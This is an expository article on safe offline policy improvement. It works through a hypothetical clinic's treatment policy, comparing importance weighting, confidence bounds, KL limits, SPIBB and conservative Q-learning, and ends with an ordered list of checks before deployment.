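| Decisions per episode | β = 5 | β = 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 902 | 388 |
| 5 | 953 | 596 | 9 |
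| 10 | 908 | 355 | Below 1 |
| 50 | 616 | 6 | Below 1 |

At β = 1, with only five decisions per episode, a handful of episodes would determine the whole estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that methods relying on importance weights need data that grows exponentially with episode length. A useful check may therefore be possible for one decision but not for a course of treatment at the same β.

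### Why the training log cannot judge the policy

If the clinic applies importance weights to the log that produced Q, the estimated value at β = 1 is exactly 1.711, the same value that Q already gives. The weights turn the logged frequencies into the new policy's probabilities, but the rewards of each treatment still average to the same estimates, including 4.0 for D.

A second log would give 1.254 on average, which is the true value. The clinic can also combine the log with its value model in a *doubly robust* estimate, which adds a weighted average of the model's errors on fresh records:

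Σ_a π(a)·Q(a) + (1/n)·Σ_i w_i·(r_i − Q(a_i))

The first part is 1.711. On fresh records, D's rewards average 0.5 instead of 4.0, so the correction averages −0.457 and the total is again 1.254. On the training log, the correction would be zero. Fresh records help here because the correction uses observed outcomes. Bastani and colleagues found that a separate sample can still show false gains when a predictive model scores it.

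Testing many policies makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, point out that if each safety test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability δ, testing two policies and deploying either one that passes can raise the probability of deploying a bad policy to 2δ. They use a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate, then test it once on the rest. If the candidate fails, their method returns no policy.

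This split is a problem for the clinic because a fifth of its log would contain only about two records of D. Testing more policies later adds further risk. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the chance of at least one mistake in k rounds to kδ, capped at 1. If the clinic tested one new policy a month at δ = 5 per cent, its chance of approving a bad one within a year could therefore be as high as 60 per cent.

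### A lower bound on the new policy's value

Thomas and colleagues approve a policy only if a lower confidence bound on its value is at least as high as a standard the user sets, such as the old policy's performance. They compare three ways to calculate the bound.

Three methods can set a lower bound on a policy's average return from logged data. A concentration inequality cuts off very large weighted returns and subtracts an allowance for the remaining variation. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it is very cautious. A t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed. A bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. In 100,000 simulated trials with skewed data like those that importance weights produce, the concentration inequality never overstated the true mean, although the permitted error rate was 5 per cent. The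 t-test was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5 per cent with larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5 per cent throughout.

Suppose every treatment succeeds half the time and the clinic tests the β = 1 policy on 1,000 fresh records. The t-test would typically give a lower bound of about 0.45. The concentration inequality would give about 0.38, even with the best cut-off, which reduces the weight of D's records from 13 to less than 2. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic and says that practitioners use normal approximations instead.

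All three bounds assume that future patients will resemble past ones, and they require the old policy's true probabilities, which a clinic has to estimate. Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. This also helps when the new policy takes actions the old one never took, because those actions add nothing to the estimate, which then errs on the low side.

A policy close to the old one is much easier to approve. The clinic can estimate the gain by using w − 1 in place of w, which removes the noise that the two policies share. In a typical fresh log, the 95 per cent lower bound on the gain would reach zero at about 2,500 records for β = 5, 6,100 for β = 2 and 290,000 for β = 1. The β = 1 policy is slightly better than the doctors', but the clinic could probably never prove it.

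### How far the return can fall

A limit on divergence can also bound the damage without any estimate of the new policy's value. The argument starts from the *performance-difference lemma*, which Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara (2021), in *Cautious Policy Programming*, take from earlier work by Kakade and Langford:

return of π − return of π_b = 1/(1−γ) · E[ Σ_a π(a|s)·A(s,a) ]

A is the true advantage under the old policy, and the expectation is over the states that the *new* policy visits. The proof adds up the advantages along a path, and the state values cancel between neighbouring steps as before.

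The old policy's advantages, averaged over its own actions, are zero in every state. So if its true action values in a state span a range R, a new policy can lose at most R·√(KL/2) in that state. Aminian and colleagues prove this for a single decision with R = 1, with the KL divergence in either direction.

The β = 1 policy has a divergence of 0.279 nats from the doctors' policy. Since the clinic's true values span 1.5, it can be at most 0.56 worse than the doctors' policy, however wrong the estimate for D is. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the divergence must be below 0.009 nats, which β = 5 achieves but β = 3 does not. The bound only limits the possible loss, so it can't show that a policy is an improvement.

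In sequential problems, the losses from each decision add up. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the divergence is at most 0.01 nats in every state. Let R be the most that the choice of action in any state can change expected future reward. If R is 1, the bound allows the return to fall by up to 7.1 out of a possible 100. If one action can lose all future reward, R may be close to 100 and the bound is useless.

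The guarantee needs a limit in every state the new policy reaches, and most methods don't impose one. The performance bound that Han and colleagues prove contains the largest KL divergence in any state, but their algorithm constrains only an average over logged states. The return in their bound also includes a bonus for randomness. Zhu and colleagues discuss an older result that guarantees improvement when a sufficiently small share of a new policy is mixed into the old one, provided the new policy's true advantage, averaged over the old policy's states, is positive. Calculating a safe share requires finding maxima over all states, which they say has confined such methods to small problems.

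### Copying the old policy where records are few

Laroche and colleagues' method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), uses record counts directly. In each state, it copies the old policy's probability for any action with fewer than N records and gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N. The clinic's result depends heavily on N.

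| Threshold N | Treatments copied | New policy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 100% D | 0.500 |
| 50 | D | 99% C, 1% D | 1.985 |
| 100 | C and D | 90% B, 9% C, 1% D | 1.535 |
| 500 | B, C and D | The doctors' own | 1.235 |

With a threshold of N = 50, SPIBB keeps D at 1 per cent however high its estimate is. The resulting policy is still 2.4 nats from the doctors' policy, a distance at which a Gibbs policy would give D to most patients. SPIBB allows large moves where records are plentiful, while a KL penalty discourages every large move. But the success at N = 50 is partly luck, because C's estimate has a standard error of about 0.5, as large as its lead over B, so B could have ranked above C in another log.

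Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the old one's, where

ζ = 4·V_max/(1−γ) · √[(2/N)·log(2·S·A·2^S/δ)] − estimated improvement

V_max is the largest possible absolute return, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem assumes a finite problem and a log generated by a known old policy. The result is too loose to justify the thresholds that work in practice. For the paper's grid of 25 states with γ = 0.95, N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, while the return is at most 1.

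The case for SPIBB therefore rests on its experiments, which are unusually thorough. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs for each setting and measured the average performance of the learned policies and that of the worst 1 per cent. On the grid, ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, because even large logs contained some actions only once or twice. A variant of SPIBB that is allowed to reduce the probability of rarely logged actions outperformed the old policy even in the worst 1 per cent, although it has not been proved safe.

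On random problems with 50 states, only the SPIBB methods remained safe when the old policy was very good. They were too cautious with small logs when the old policy was poor, and ordinary learning was then both safer and better on average. The choice between SPIBB and ordinary learning should therefore depend on how much the clinic already trusts its doctors.

Later papers relax some of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for finite problems when the learner has to estimate the old policy from the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a softer version of SPIBB was safer and performed better on average than the original at a threshold of 10.

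### The guarantee for conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for conservative Q-learning. They first show that the method maximises estimated return minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy. One plus this divergence is exactly the number of records divided by the effective sample size. For a single decision, the largest loss in their Theorem 3.6 therefore simplifies to

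ζ = 2C·√(A / effective sample size) − estimated improvement

where A is the number of actions, and C/√n bounds the error in the average of n rewards. So this method penalises the same quantity that makes a policy hard to evaluate.

The theorem assumes a finite table of states and actions, an exactly solved objective and a known C. For sequences, the loss grows with the square of the horizon. The sampling-error argument works for any policy, so we can apply it to the Gibbs policy at β = 1. If C is 10, which allows two standard errors, the limit ζ is 1.59. This is too loose to be useful, since giving everyone D would lose only 0.735. Weighting each treatment's possible error by the change in its probability, then adding the results, gives a much tighter limit of 0.11.

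| Rule | Do record counts affect the policy? | What the guarantee needs | Patients given D |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | No | A known range of true values, and a limit in every state | 13% |
| SPIBB, N = 50 | Yes, through the threshold | The old policy and a large enough N | 1% |
| Chi-squared penalty from conservative Q-learning, α = 1 | No, unless α depends on them | Enough records for the size of α | 2.4% |
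| Lower confidence bound | Yes, through approval or rejection | Separate records and the old policy's probabilities | 1% if the policy fails |

The KL penalty is the easiest of these rules to apply, but it protects least against D. Only the confidence bound tests the policy on outcomes that weren't used to produce it.

### Evidence from applications

A guarantee proved for a finite table is weak evidence of how a neural network trained on real data will perform. In Han and colleagues' comparison on simulated blood-glucose control, the logged data scored 73.9, while Conservative Q-learning scored 11.0 and four other established offline methods scored between 8 and 30. Plain imitation and TD3+BC, which both stay close to the logged actions, did about as well as the logged data. ACPO did best on this task, but on another of the seven it scored 67.1, below the logged data's 73.6.

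These results favour staying close to logged actions when a mistake could harm a patient. They also show why a clinic shouldn't deploy a method based on its average benchmark score, since conservative Q-learning performed about as well as the logged data or better on the other six tasks. But the results come from a simulator, and no patient was treated using any of these policies.

Chen, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Long-Term User Behavior Prediction in Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, trained a diffusion policy to imitate logged recommendations while favouring those with high estimated value. They report consistent gains over existing methods on six logged datasets and in a simulated environment. Neither test shows how real users would respond to recommendations they had never received. A preliminary experiment in the simulator is more useful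 for planning checks, because it showed that two earlier recommenders had much lower click-through rates for users with long histories, which an average over all users would have hidden.

Thomas and colleagues tested their approval procedure on two small simulated problems and on a digital marketing task with data from a Fortune 20 company. Their procedure is closer to what a business needs than a benchmark score, because it can end without recommending a policy. Its main drawbacks are that it requires heavy computation and more data than ordinary learning.

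Live tests are rarer. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques et al., 2019) trained chatbots on a fixed set of human conversations, with a KL penalty towards a pre-trained language model. When people talked to these chatbots, they did better than ones trained with earlier offline methods. This is stronger evidence than a score on logged conversations, because people could react to sentences that the log didn't contain. But the study doesn't show that a KL penalty alone is enough for a clinic, where a bad prescription would do much more harm than a bad reply from a chatbot.

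### An order for the checks

A clinic can start with the checks that need no new outcomes and stop as soon as a policy fails.

1. **Support.** List every action that the policy makes more likely, with its number of records. At β = 2, D rises from 10 to 38 patients in 1,000 on the strength of ten records, which is reason enough to hold it at the doctors' rate. Actions with no records should keep a probability of zero, even if a fitted reference model allows them.
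2. **Effective sample size.** Calculate it for whole episodes and for each large group of patients, and check that the weights average about one. If it is too small, choose a policy closer to the old one. Following the β = 1 policy for half the patients and the doctors' policy for the rest, at random, would raise it from 388 to 717.
3. **A lower confidence bound against the old policy.** Use records that played no part in training or in choosing β, and test one policy. If the lower bound on the gain is below zero, keep the old policy.
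4. **KL divergence by state.** Look at the largest values and at the states the new policy would make more common. A small average can hide a complete change of treatment for a few patients.
5. **A limited live trial.** Assign a small random share of patients to the new policy, with the old one ready to take over.

The trial, unlike the confidence bound, is for finding problems that no reweighting of the log can reveal, such as a side effect missing from the reward, a software mistake or a change in the kind of patients who arrive. The clinic would need about 110,000 patients in each of two groups to detect the β = 2 policy's gain of 0.035 by comparing the groups. It could detect the same gain by reweighting about 6,100 fresh records, because the two policies mostly agree.

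A trial can still miss a rare harm. If 300 patients follow the β = 2 policy, about 11 will receive D. Even if none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as 24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Doctors should therefore review each use of D separately, even if the average outcome in the trial is good.

The clinic should decide in advance what would end the trial, and count each planned look at the results as another test. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) automates part of this process for single decisions, using upper and lower confidence bounds to deploy new models safely. Automatic switching works best when outcomes arrive quickly. Laroche and colleagues note that some treatments take several years to assess, so a bad update could stay in use for a long time. When outcomes are this slow, the clinic should enrol patients slowly and keep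 the doctors' policy as the default until the results arrive.
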